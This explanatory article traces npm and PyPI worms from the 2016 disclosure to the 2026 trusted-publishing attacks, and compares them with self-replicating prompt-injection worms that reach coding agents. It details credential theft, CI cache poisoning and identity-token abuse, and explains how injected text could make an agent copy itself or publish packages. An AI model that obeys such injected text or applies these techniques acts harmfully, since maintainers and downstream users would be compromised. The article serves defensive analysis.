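# Self-propagating worms in package registries, self-copying prompts, and coding agents that can publish

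## Registries, publishing rights, and what makes a program or a prompt a worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine or account to the next without an attacker steering each step. Since September 2025, a series of worms has spread through npm, the main public source of shared JavaScript code. They steal the credentials that developers use to publish software, then use them to publish more infected software. Researchers have separately built worms out of plain text instructions that one AI application reads, follows and passes on to another. Both kinds can now reach the same machine because coding agents, which use a language model to write code, also install shared code, read text from strangers and sometimes have permission to publish.

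Postman, a company that makes tools for software developers, lost control of 17 of its packages in about fifteen minutes on the evening of 23 November 2025. At 21:00 Pacific time, an automated build for one of its projects downloaded the newest releases from AsyncAPI, an outside project on which some Postman services depend. A worm had infected those releases about five hours earlier. The build had access to a secret token that let anyone holding it publish Postman's packages, and the worm used it to publish three infected versions of each of the 17, or 51 releases that could each spread the worm further. According to Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, Postman staff first reported odd publishing activity just after midnight and revoked the token half an hour later. The last infected versions came down at 07:56, almost eleven hours after the build, though Chehab says elsewhere that they were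 available for about six hours.

Apart from the worm itself, everything in that sequence is ordinary software practice.

### Packages, versions and install scripts

A package is a bundle of code that a developer publishes for others to reuse. A package registry is a public service that stores and distributes packages, and a package manager is the program on a developer's machine that downloads them. "npm" is the name of both the JavaScript registry and its package manager. The registry holds millions of packages. GitHub, the code-hosting company, bought npm in 2020.

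If a project uses package A, and A uses package B, then A is a direct dependency of the project and B is an indirect one. Indirect dependencies add up quickly. In early 2016, the developer Sam Saccone counted 463 dependencies, including indirect ones, in PhoneGap, a toolkit for building mobile apps. His *npm hydra worm disclosure* reports that 276 npm accounts could publish new versions of those packages, so anyone installing PhoneGap was trusting all 276 account holders.

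Each release carries a version number in three parts, such as 1.0.4. By convention, a bug fix raises the third number, a compatible new feature the second, and a breaking change the first. Projects usually specify a range of versions rather than an exact one. In npm, a tilde before 1.0.4 allows later bug fixes, and a caret also allows new features. Ranges let bug fixes reach users without anyone editing a file, so a worm can spread the same way by labeling its poisoned version as a bug fix.

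A lockfile records the exact versions of the direct and indirect packages that a project last used, so that later installations reproduce the same set even if newer versions have appeared. Postman's build ran on a project without a proper lockfile, so it picked up AsyncAPI releases that were only hours old. A lockfile doesn't protect a developer who updates while a poisoned version is available, because the update writes that version into the file.

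Downloading malicious code does no harm until something runs it. For most of npm's history, installing a package was enough to run malicious code in it, because a package can include install scripts, commands that the package manager runs automatically before, during or after installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile components for the user's machine. The scripts run without a sandbox and with the full permissions of whoever started the installation. As Saccone put it, "anything that you can do, the scripts can do."

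Version 12 of npm, released in 2026, no longer runs scripts from dependencies unless the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). This removes the easiest trigger, but how much more it prevents is debatable. In npm's *Community questions following the eslint security incident* (2018), the registry's staff predicted that attackers who lost install scripts would move their payload into the package's ordinary code, which the developer would probably run moments later anyway. Checkmarx raised the same doubt about the new default in *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits*. The doubt seems fair, since an automated build usually also runs the project's tests, which load the packages.

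### Who can publish

A package's maintainers have the right to release new versions of it. A maintainer can log in with a password, but for tools that run unattended, npm issues access tokens, which are strings of characters that stand in for the username and password. A build service holding a token can carry out npm tasks "as you", in the words of npm's *About access tokens*. The registry accepts a release sent with a valid token, but the token does not show whether the sender was the maintainer, the maintainer's build system or a thief.

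Tokens are mainly stored in a configuration file on the developer's computer or in the secret store of a continuous integration (CI) service, which automatically builds, tests and releases a project whenever its code changes. The service runs each job on a CI runner, a temporary machine that exists only for that job. In Postman's case, the worm infected a runner on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. The runner's short life did not stop the worm, which needed only a few minutes and left its copies in the registry.

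Two-factor authentication (2FA) should stop a thief who has only the token, because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key. But a runner has nobody there to touch the key, so npm lets maintainers create tokens that bypass 2FA, and it accepts a release backed by either 2FA or one of these tokens. Maintainers can also set a package to refuse all tokens. The 17 packages that Postman lost were the ones that the token could publish and that nobody had set to refuse tokens.

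Until the summer of 2026, an attacker who stole a bypass token could also use it to create more tokens or add a new maintainer, and so keep access after the victim revoked the original. On 31 July, GitHub announced in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) that those actions now require a live 2FA check. As of December 2026, an attacker can still use a stolen token to publish a poisoned version without that check, but GitHub plans to remove direct publishing from these tokens in January 2027.

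A publishing credential is any secret or identity that lets its holder release a package. The most common kind is a stored token. A newer arrangement, trusted publishing, instead gives an approved automated workflow a short-lived identity. Malware can still reach short-lived credentials. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that ChainDrop, a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages, could pull temporary credentials from the memory of GitHub's runners.

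### The loop that makes a worm

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run without a host program and can spread "a fully working version of itself" to other computers. A virus, by contrast, adds itself to other programs and stays inactive until someone runs them. Read literally, these definitions make the npm worms hard to classify, because they write themselves into other people's packages and each copy stays inactive in the registry until a person or a build installs it, which is fairly virus-like. But Spafford also wanted such programs named for how they propagate, not for what their creators intended or how much damage they did. By that standard, a worm is usefully defined as a program that enters a host, runs there, finds the next host and copies itself to it, with each copy repeating the process.

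An attack that plants malicious code in a package is a hijack rather than a worm if the code does not copy itself. In late August 2025, attackers slipped malicious code into nx, a development toolkit with as many as six million downloads a week. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the code searched each victim's machine for GitHub and npm tokens, among other secrets, and posted them in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account. The code had collected the credentials that would have let it infect more packages, but it never used them to publish itself. A few weeks later, a phishing campaign used fake npm messages asking developers to "update" their login settings, and put code for diverting cryptocurrency payments into at least two dozen packages. That code did not spread itself either, and defenders contained it quickly.

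A hijacker has to trick more maintainers to reach more packages, while a worm gains publishing rights from its victims as it spreads. In Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack*, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido says the attacker behind the September 2025 worm does not have to choose targets, because the program uses whatever publishing rights each new victim holds. Somebody still has to install each copy, but that does little to slow the worm on a registry where builds fetch new versions around the clock.

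### The same loop in text

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools on a developer's behalf. Like other applications of language models, it receives both the user's request and the material it is working on, such as a web page, an email or a project file, as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting a sentence in the material that the system then treats as an instruction.

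Most injected text tries to make the system do one thing, such as reveal a secret, which makes it the counterpart of a hijack. A self-replicating prompt also makes the model reproduce the injected text in its output, where another AI system will read it. Researchers have demonstrated this, for example with Morris II, a 2024 worm that targets AI email assistants. Such prompts spread through the same steps as the npm worms, but the mechanism at each step is different.

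| Step | Code worm in a registry | Self-replicating prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a host | A developer or CI runner installs a poisoned version | An AI system reads a message, document or file containing the text |
| Runs | An install script starts it, or the project loads the package | The model follows the text as an instruction |
| Finds the next host | It searches for publishing credentials and the packages they cover | It goes wherever the application already sends output: replies, shared files, stored notes |
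| Copies itself | It publishes new versions that contain it | The model repeats the text in its output |

A code worm needs a publishing credential to make its next hop, so revoking the credential stops that branch. A self-copying prompt may not need a stolen credential, because the application already has permission to send email or write files. But code copies itself exactly and runs the same way every time, while a prompt depends on a model following it at every hop, and the model may ignore it or paraphrase it into something harmless.

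A coding agent can host either kind of worm. It installs packages, so a poisoned version can run on its machine, and it reads outside text, so an injected instruction can reach its model. If it also holds a publishing credential, an injected instruction could in principle make it publish a new release on a public registry.

### Precedents from 1988, 2016 and 2018

Morris II takes its name from the worm Robert T. Morris released on 2 November 1988, which reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Two of the ways it got in were bugs, one in a service that answered queries about a machine's users and the other in a debugging option of the mail program sendmail. Programmers at Berkeley had interim measures against the worm in less than twelve hours and patches soon after.

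Its other methods look more like those of the npm worms. The program guessed passwords from word lists (some sites reported that it guessed more than half of theirs) and then tried each one on the same person's accounts elsewhere. It also read the files on each machine that listed other machines whose users could log in without a password. Then it copied itself across, in Spafford's words, "as if it were an authorized user performing a standard remote operation." A patch does not fix that, because nothing has malfunctioned. Spafford thought the remote-access mechanism would have to be removed, and he saw promise in a system whose keys need regular renewal, which is much the same idea that trusted publishing rests on.

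In January 2016, Saccone warned npm about worms and sent the company a working demonstration. He argued that three features, each defensible alone, together made a worm possible. Version ranges bring in new releases automatically. Developers stay logged in until they log out, so an install script can publish in their name. And nearly everyone uses one central registry. In his design, the worm first publishes itself as a new package under the victim's account. It then adds that package as a dependency to everything else the victim maintains and publishes the new versions as bug fixes. A careless installation by any one of the 276 account holders would have been enough to infect PhoneGap.

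npm answered within the week that the system was working as intended. The public notice, CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016), followed in March from the coordination centre that handles such disclosures, which knew of no practical solution. npm's case had some substance. Install scripts did useful work for many packages, and trying to predict which scripts were harmful would have been an endless contest with attackers. The company judged, in npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, that the scripts were worth more than the risk of worms. It would watch for unusual rates of publishing, and if a worm appeared it could halt all publishing and remove the infected packages.

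That answer depends entirely on someone noticing in time. At Postman, nearly three hours passed between the burst of poisoned versions and the first internal report. Saccone had also asked for login tokens that expire and a second factor for publishing. By 2018, npm offered optional 2FA. After the September 2025 worm, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* went further by requiring a second factor for publishing from a developer's own machine and limiting tokens to seven days.

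In July 2018 an attacker carried out about half of Saccone's design. A maintainer of ESLint, a widely used tool for checking JavaScript, had reused a password from other sites and had not turned on 2FA. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) gives the times. At 09:49 UTC the attacker released a malicious version of a minor package, as a test of sorts, and withdrew it 36 minutes later. At 10:40 the attacker released a malicious version of the popular package eslint-scope. Its install script sent the victim's npm configuration file, including tokens, to the attacker. A user reported the problem at 11:17, and npm removed the release at 12:37.

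npm's *Incident report* (2018) estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, but npm found no evidence that he obtained or used any. It revoked every older token on the registry regardless. Luck helped as well: the script assumed that the configuration file held a single line, and on machines where it held more the theft failed.

The eslint-scope code could not copy itself. It sent the tokens to a person, who would have had to log in and publish the next malicious release himself, and npm cancelled them the same day. Saccone had called writing the self-copying version "a trivial exercise." Shai-Hulud, the worm of September 2025, immediately used the tokens it stole to publish more malicious releases.

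## How an npm worm copies itself from one maintainer to the next

Shai-Hulud needed one working publishing credential to start. The attackers probably still had several from the nx attack three weeks earlier. According to the cloud security company Wiz, the first infected packages included several from known nx victims. Datadog's *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) reports that researchers blame tokens that nobody replaced after the nx theft. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) adds a suspected second route, using stolen GitHub tokens to obtain npm tokens. That is plausible because someone who can change a project's code on GitHub can often change its automated builds, and a build that publishes packages may hold an npm token.

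Trend Micro instead says the chain began with a phishing email disguised as an npm security alert. But Trend Micro treats the worm and that month's cryptocurrency theft as one attack, whereas Datadog treats them as two and traces only the theft to phishing. The nx explanation fits the early victims better.

### From an installation to a working token

The loop begins when someone installs a poisoned version of a package. SafeDep's *npm Supply Chain Attack Exposes Private Repositories, AWS Credentials and More* compares a poisoned release of a small library, @ctrl/deluge, with an earlier clean release. The compressed package had grown from 12 kilobytes to 2 megabytes. The file that describes the package had a new version number and one new line, a script set to run after installation.

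This step fails if the package manager doesn't run install scripts, or if a lockfile holds the project to an older version. It also failed on Windows, which the worm deliberately skipped, according to an analysis by the security firm StepSecurity that Krebs on Security cites. A cooldown, which delays installing any new version for a set number of days after its release, can also block this step if somebody else spots the poisoned version in the meantime. Kurmi (2025), in *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised*, points to a project that avoided the worm this way, though the cooldown check was a product of his own company, StepSecurity.

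Once running, the worm searched the victim's machine for secrets using TruffleHog, a legitimate tool it downloaded to find passwords and keys left in files. It also used GitHub's command-line program to get the user's login token, and it collected cloud credentials, some of them from environment variables, which are settings that a system passes to the programs it runs. To copy itself, the worm needed only an npm token, which it took from npm's configuration file. If a machine had no npm token, the worm could not copy itself from there, even if it found other secrets.

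The worm then used the token to look up the owner's username in the npm registry, which it needed for the next step. A successful lookup also confirmed that the token still worked. If the token had expired or the owner had revoked it, the loop ended here.

Separately from copying itself, the worm sent stolen secrets to the attackers in two ways. If it found a GitHub token, it posted the secrets in a new public GitHub repository, as the nx code had. It also sent them to a web service whose free plan allows only 100 requests, according to ramimac.me. The service quickly deactivated that address, though secrets were still visible on GitHub. The worm could still spread without the address because each copy used the npm token it found on the infected machine.

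### From a token to new releases

The worm used the username to search the registry for packages that the account maintains. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido told Krebs on Security that it targeted the 20 most popular. Because the search is by account, it can also return packages that the token isn't allowed to publish, such as those set to refuse all tokens. Attempts to publish those packages fail, but in the code of the November version, a failure on one package doesn't stop the worm from trying the others.

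For each package on the list, the worm downloaded the published release, unpacked it, and added the install script and a copy of itself. It copied the file it was running from, so it didn't have to fetch its code from elsewhere. It then raised the last part of the version number by one, which made the poisoned version look like a bug fix, and repacked the package. Because the worm worked from the published release, the poisoned code didn't have to pass through the project's source on GitHub, where other developers might have noticed it.

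In the code that SafeDep published, the worm raised a package's version number only if it had exactly three parts. A package whose latest release was 2.0.0-beta.1 would have escaped, because the worm would have tried to reuse that number, which npm doesn't allow.

The worm then released the new version with the same command a maintainer would use, authenticated by the maintainer's token, and the registry accepted it. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that package registries should immediately require a person to approve every release with a phishing-proof second factor. That would stop the worm from spreading at this step. Weaver, who called fully automated publishing "a proven recipe for disaster," accepts that the requirement would also end the unattended releases many projects rely on.

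So far the worm has spread only within one account. It reaches another maintainer when someone with different publishing rights installs one of the new versions, but many installations don't spread it any further. During the November outbreak, an engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed a poisoned package, and the attackers used the stolen credentials to get into the company's GitHub organization. But the worm never got into the company's own packages, so it didn't spread further on npm through that engineer.

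Eriksen compared the worm to a virus that can lie dormant. A poisoned version that nobody has removed does nothing until the right person accidentally installs it, which can restart the spread. The worm also seems to have infected some packages more than once. Kurmi lists two consecutive poisoned versions of @ctrl/tinycolor, a color-handling library with more than two million downloads a week, and Postman later had three poisoned versions of each of its compromised packages. Either the worm didn't check whether a package was already infected, or it infected the package again anyway.

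The September worm had a second way of collecting credentials. If it found a GitHub token, it added an automated workflow to every repository the token could reach, and the workflow sent that repository's secrets to the attackers. Wiz reports that it also copied companies' private repositories into public ones. These steps didn't publish any packages, but they gave the attackers more tokens to use themselves. ramimac.me suggests that the attackers used npm tokens leaked from early victims to infect more packages. If so, they spread the worm partly by hand in September.

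### The step missing from the nx attack

The nx attack of August 2025 stole the same kinds of secret and also began with a stolen npm token. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers got the token through an nx workflow that checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The workflow passed each title to a command line without first making it safe, so it ran the commands that the attackers had put in a title.

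GitHub normally keeps outsiders' pull requests from accessing a project's secrets, but this workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, which runs with the project's own permissions. The commands captured a GitHub token that could change the repository. The attackers used it to start the project's publishing workflow on a branch where they had replaced one of its scripts, and the replacement sent them the npm token.

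The attackers used that token to publish malicious versions of nx, which stayed on the registry for four hours. The nx team noticed these versions because they lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source commit and workflow behind a release. npm still installs packages that lack one. The malicious code collected victims' npm tokens but never used them to publish anything.

Every malicious nx release came from one token that the attackers had stolen from the nx team. Once npm had revoked the team's tokens and removed the releases, no victim's machine was publishing more. Revoking a single maintainer's token could not stop Shai-Hulud, because the worm could still publish new versions through every other maintainer it had infected.

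Shai-Hulud is a worm because it uses the stolen npm token to publish a release containing a copy of itself. Without that step, it would be much the same as the nx attack, which also put secrets in public repositories. The step isn't hard to add, since the repackaging and publishing code that SafeDep printed is a few dozen lines long.

The nx attack did serious damage even though its code did not copy itself into other maintainers' packages. Datadog reports that the first leak exposed more than 2,000 different secrets, and the attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. If Shai-Hulud did start with tokens stolen in the nx attack, a person eventually carried out the spread to another maintainer that the nx code had not automated.

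### What Shai-Hulud 2.0 changed

The second version appeared on 24 November 2025 and used the same kind of gap as the nx attack. One of the first victims was PostHog, which makes software for analyzing how people use apps. According to ilert's *Posthog*, a summary of the company's post-mortem, someone opened a pull request from a throwaway account on 18 November and quickly closed it. The pull request changed a script that PostHog ran under pull_request_target, and the altered script sent out a GitHub token that belonged to one of the company's bots.

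Five days later, the attacker used that token to push a modified workflow that exposed the project's stored secrets, including its npm publishing token. Poisoned versions of PostHog's packages went live at 04:11 UTC on 24 November. PostHog had removed them and revoked the tokens by 09:30.

Makari's *Shai Hulud Attacks Persist Through GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities* reports that the flaw had been in PostHog's workflow since 11 September and that GitHub had warned about it. Makari found a similar flaw at AsyncAPI and thinks the attackers seeded the first poisoned versions by hand. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) says the campaign developed from opportunistic compromises into "engineered, targeted attacks," and the patient work at PostHog fits that description. Makari also lists Postman among the projects whose workflows the attackers exploited to break in, but Chehab,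 writing for Postman, says the worm arrived when an ordinary build installed AsyncAPI's packages. Chehab's account deserves more weight, and it implies that the worm spread to Postman from another project instead of starting there.

#### Earlier execution and a separate runtime

The install script now ran before installation instead of after it, so the worm could run even if the installation later failed. Unit 42 says this "dramatically widened" the impact, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) found that 99 percent of infections came through the pre-install script. Because the worm added that script to every package it infected, the figure can't show how many machines a post-install script would have missed, only that the worm depended heavily on install scripts. Websites that loaded PostHog's code directly in the browser, without an npm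 installation, were safe.

The script started a small file that installed Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and Bun then ran the main payload. Most npm tools run on a different program, Node.js. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) suggests that the attackers switched to Bun to evade security software that monitors Node.js. Installing Bun required an extra download, which a build machine with tight limits on outgoing connections could have blocked. The worm's contents changed between copies, which defeats detection by digital fingerprint, but the names of its two files stayed the same, so Postman wrote a rule that blocks any file with either name.

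#### Secrets from CI runners

The November worm mostly ran on automated build machines. Wiz recovered about 24,000 files describing the systems where it had run, about half of them unique, and estimated that 23 percent of infections were on developers' own machines. Among the build machines, GitHub Actions was by far the most common CI service. The exact share is uncertain because the worm can infect one project's builds repeatedly, but it makes sense that build machines were good hosts. They install packages constantly, and some are set up to publish packages, which gives the worm access to a publishing token.

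The worm also tried to obtain the temporary credentials that cloud providers issue to their own machines, and to read the services where Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers store passwords and keys. Wiz found that the file meant to hold the contents of those services was always empty, although early coverage had emphasized this part of the attack. Wiz suspects that an error with any one of the three providers made the whole routine fail, which would have happened on nearly every machine, since few use all three.

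#### Public repositories as shared storage

Like the September worm, the new one uploaded stolen secrets to a public GitHub repository under the victim's account. If a machine had no GitHub token, the worm could now also use an earlier victim's account. It searched GitHub for the description that all its repositories shared, opened the repositories of earlier victims and used the first token that still worked. The new victim's secrets then appeared under the earlier victim's account. Wiz points out that a company trying to learn whether it had lost anything would need to search all the leaked data, which came to more than 30,000 repositories.

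The worm could borrow a GitHub token only if the old repositories were still public and at least one token in them still worked. A borrowed token helped only with storing data and didn't let the worm publish to npm, so replication still required an npm token on the machine itself. But the repositories also contained leaked npm tokens that anyone could collect, and Wiz found about a week after the outbreak that more than 60 percent of those npm tokens were still valid.

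Datadog stresses that the November worm could replicate without contacting a command server, as the September worm had also done by copying itself from its own running file. The main change in November was that the worm could borrow a GitHub token, so it could upload secrets even from a machine that had none. The worm also registered infected machines as GitHub Actions runners, which would let the attackers send them commands through GitHub, though Datadog believed on 25 November that nobody had used this yet.

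If a copy of the worm found neither a usable GitHub token nor an npm token, it tried to delete the user's files. GitLab (2025) calls this a "dead man's switch."

The publishing routine hardly changed, except that the limit rose from 20 packages per token to 100. ChainDrop, the worm of August 2026, worked on the same principle. It started with the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, it used stolen npm credentials to infect every other package the maintainer could publish.

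### How CanisterSprawl could cross from npm to PyPI

Shai-Hulud 2.0 also appeared outside npm, in OpenVSX and Maven, but Wiz saw no active spread in either. The attackers had stolen AsyncAPI's key for OpenVSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, and AsyncAPI's *Shai-Hulud* confirms that one of the project's extensions was compromised. A poisoned PostHog release reached Maven, the main source of shared Java code, because an automated service copies npm packages there. The worm's publishing code was written for npm, so a copy that ran from a code editor still needed an npm token to spread.

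CanisterSprawl, a worm reported in April 2026, had code for publishing to both npm and PyPI, the main Python registry. It entered through an npm install script and searched for much the same secrets as its predecessors, along with saved browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. It also looked for a way to publish on PyPI. A developer who works in both JavaScript and Python may well have credentials for both registries on one laptop.

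A worm needs a different trigger in Python, because packages in Python's standard prebuilt format don't have install scripts. According to the security firm Socket, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), CanisterSprawl put its payload in a .pth file, a configuration file that Python reads whenever it starts and that can contain code. It prepared Python packages containing this file and, if it had the credentials, uploaded them to PyPI with Twine, a standard publishing tool. Someone who installed one of these packages would run the payload the next time they started any Python program in the same environment, even one that never used the package. Turning off npm's install scripts would not prevent this.

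Without PyPI credentials, CanisterSprawl could spread only through npm. Socket's analysis shows what the worm was built to do, but a poisoned Python release traced to an infected npm user would be stronger evidence that it spread to PyPI. Expel's *More supply chain compromises* likewise describes malware that tries to find and infect the victim's packages on both registries. The code names the group TeamPCP as its author, but TeamPCP denies involvement.

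CanisterSprawl sent its stolen data both to an ordinary web address and to a "canister," a program hosted on a blockchain. A canister is harder to shut down than the free web service that Shai-Hulud used, which failed in September. The second registry also makes the worm harder to stop. npm could halt all publishing on its own registry, as it planned in 2016, but it has no control over PyPI, where a worm with the right credentials could keep spreading.

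## Trusted publishing, and how worms spread through it

Shai-Hulud could copy itself only from a machine that held a working npm token. Trusted publishing lets a project release packages without keeping a token. The project names an automated workflow in advance, and the registry lets that workflow publish for a short time during each release. PyPI and RubyGems, the main registry for the Ruby language, support the same method. GitHub introduced trusted publishing on npm on 31 July 2025, several weeks before the first Shai-Hulud worm, and within a year attackers were using it to publish worms.

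### From a registered workflow to a signed release

According to npm's documentation, a maintainer starts setting up trusted publishing in the package's settings. For a project on GitHub, the maintainer enters the account or organization, the repository, and the release workflow's filename. The maintainer can also tie the registration to a GitHub environment, where the project can require someone's approval before a job runs. npm doesn't check these details when the maintainer saves them, so a misspelled name shows up only when a release fails.

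During a release, the workflow requests an identity token from GitHub, which it can get only if its settings include that permission. This OpenID Connect (OIDC) token is a signed statement of the job's repository and workflow. The npm program passes it to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the repository and workflow with those registered for the package. If they match, the registry returns a short-lived publishing token for that package only.

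If the package and its repository are both public, a release from GitHub Actions also gets a provenance attestation automatically. This is a signed record of the repository, the workflow and the commit (the exact saved state of the source code), which anyone can look up. To create it, the build uses the same identity token to identify itself to Sigstore, a public signing service. The attestation protects well against lookalike packages, because an impostor can't produce a record from the real repository.

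Trusted publishing prevents the token theft that Shai-Hulud depended on, because a worm that searches a developer's laptop finds no npm token if the project never had one. But npm's current documentation describes the trusted workflow as an addition to tokens and manual releases, so a forgotten token still works unless the maintainer has set the package to refuse tokens. GitHub (2025) described a stricter rule at the launch, telling maintainers that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized."

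The registry checks only the workflow's identity. It cannot determine who wrote the commit, who last edited the workflow or what other code is running in the same job. Someone who controls any of those can publish without stealing a stored secret. The TanStack attack showed that attackers could extract the identity behind npm's short-lived tokens from a running job, although npm's documentation says the tokens "cannot be extracted or reused."

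### Taking the identity of a running job

TanStack makes open-source libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing an npm token. This started a wave known as Mini Shai-Hulud. Tanner Linsley of TanStack explained how the attack happened in a post-mortem the same day, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*.

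That morning the attacker had opened a pull request whose title described it as a small clean-up. TanStack had a workflow that measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages, and it ran under pull_request_target, the trigger that the nx and PostHog attackers had also exploited. The workflow built the attacker's code to take the measurement. Its author had seen the danger and given that job read-only permissions. But those permissions didn't cover the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again, and the job shared its cache with the release workflow.

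The attacker's code put a poisoned set of packages in the cache, under the label that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it, leaving nothing visible. Nothing more happened for almost eight hours.

At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's program. Because the workflow had a legitimate reason to request identity tokens, the program could get one too. Linsley writes in one place that it requested a token and in another that it read one from the runner's memory; code inside the job can do either. The program then published directly to the registry. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests and the workflow skipped the remaining steps. Another merge a minute later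 started a second round of publishing, so each package had two malicious versions.

The attacker combined existing techniques, and Linsley argues that no single one would have been enough. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described the cache attack in 2024, and the code for reading the runner's memory came from an attack in March 2025 and included a comment crediting its source. The worm spread from TanStack in the same way as Shai-Hulud and reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

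The attestations on TanStack's malicious releases named the real repository, release workflow and main branch, so anyone who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Several reports said the attestations met Level 3 of SLSA, an industry standard for build security. SLSA (2026) disputes this. npm's attestations reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't alter another's cache and no build can reach the signing credentials. A service that met those rules would have blocked this attack. On GitHub, though, projects reach Level 3 by calling a shared release workflow, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

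The one visible oddity was that both runs that published malware had failed, and a failed run shouldn't publish anything. SLSA suggests alerting when one does. That alert would have caught this attacker, but Linsley considers the broken tests lucky and thinks a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

GitHub has since blocked this route with two changes made in June (GitHub, 2026). Workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the shared cache, and GitHub's standard tool for fetching a project's code no longer fetches outsiders' code in the riskiest kinds of workflow unless the project opts out. npm also rejects identity tokens from pull_request_target runs, but this would not have helped TanStack, because the token in that case came from an ordinary release.

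Linsley's broader complaint still applies. Once a maintainer has set up trusted publishing, "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token," and nobody reviews individual releases. He proposed either going back to short-lived ordinary tokens with manual review or detecting releases that come from an unexpected step of the workflow.

### IronWorm builds the exchange into the worm

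A person prepared the TanStack attack for one particular project, whereas IronWorm, which the security company JFrog described on 3 June 2026, has code of its own for using trusted publishing. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) traces the infection to a developer whose stolen credentials the worm used to push 57 malicious commits to repositories across nine GitHub accounts and organizations. The worm signed these commits with the name "claude" to make them look like the work of a coding assistant. It also copied the date of each project's last genuine commit, so one malicious commit appeared to be 13 years old.

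The commits added a program to each project, along with an instruction to run it during installation or building. If the program detects that it is running on a CI runner, it goes through the same token exchange as a legitimate release and publishes an infected version of the package. A worm with only GitHub credentials can therefore publish to npm using the identity of the project's automation.

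It is less clear how often IronWorm has done this. JFrog noticed that every package belonging to one npm account had received a malicious new version within the same short period, took this as a sign of automated publishing, and then found the exchange routine in the code. The worm could have published those versions through this routine, but it also steals registry tokens and could have used one of those instead. JFrog distinguishes this routine from another, which replaces a project's workflow with one that collects its secrets, because none of the victims it identified had been hit by the second routine.

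The exchange works only in a job that has permission to request identity tokens and belongs to the workflow that the maintainer registered. A worm in an ordinary test job can't use it. But release jobs often install and test other people's packages. The example workflow in npm's documentation downloads the project's dependencies, builds the project, runs its tests and publishes it, all in one job with that permission. If one of those dependencies is a poisoned version, its code can run where the identity token is available. The example does turn off caching, which the TanStack attacker exploited, and includes a comment never to use it in release builds.

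The publishing token also covers only one package, whereas an npm token may cover everything a maintainer publishes. This narrower scope protects large projects less, because they often release many packages from one repository. Attackers compromised 42 TanStack packages through one workflow, for example.

### When the attacker controls the repository

An attacker who can push changes to a repository can abuse trusted publishing without poisoning a cache or searching a runner's memory. On 1 June 2026, more than 30 packages from Red Hat's cloud services carried a worm called Miasma. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how a compromised maintainer account pushed a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches (separate lines of development within the repository). Red Hat's protection rules covered the main branch, which the attacker never touched. npm's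 registration form has a field for the workflow's filename but not for a branch, so a counterfeit file with the right name could pass the check.

The optional environment field can close this gap, because a GitHub environment can restrict which branches may use it. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* estimates that adding the missing setting takes about five minutes per package. This setting would have done little against ChainDrop, because the attacker worked on the main branch and left the release workflow unchanged.

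ChainDrop began on 4 August 2026 in the GitHub account of Jared Wray, whose keyv library has more than 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the preparation from the repository's history. Someone using Wray's account pushed a commit that looked like a routine release. It raised the version number in 26 files and added the worm and an install script. It also added a test that required the install script to be there, which made the script look like a deliberate feature. The attacker deleted the test shortly before the release.

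The attacker had evidently studied how keyv made its releases. The project deliberately kept the setting for which major version npm gives to users who don't specify one outside the repository. The malicious commit rewrote the release script so that a file inside the repository overrode that setting and made version 6.0.0 the default. The attacker then created a release on GitHub, as Wray would have done. This started keyv's real workflow, which built the malicious commit and published it through trusted publishing about half an hour after the first malicious change.

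The keyv 6.0.0 release passed every check, and its attestation is genuine and correctly names the attacker's commit. The absence of an attestation had exposed the malicious nx releases, but keyv users had no such clue. A comparison with the previous release showed no changes to the library's own code, so reviewing that code would have found nothing either. npm accepted the release even though its commits lacked the cryptographic signature that a developer can add to show who made them. The missing signatures led Likhith to suspect a stolen GitHub token or a hijacked session.

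Likhith concludes that provenance proves which commit was built, but "cannot prove the commit was authorized." SLSA's separate rules for source code partly fill this gap. They call for a record of whether a commit went through the required review and whose accounts took part, and a cautious user could refuse packages without that record. This would help most at companies and large projects. A package with only one maintainer has nobody else to review a change, and an attacker with that person's account could approve it too.

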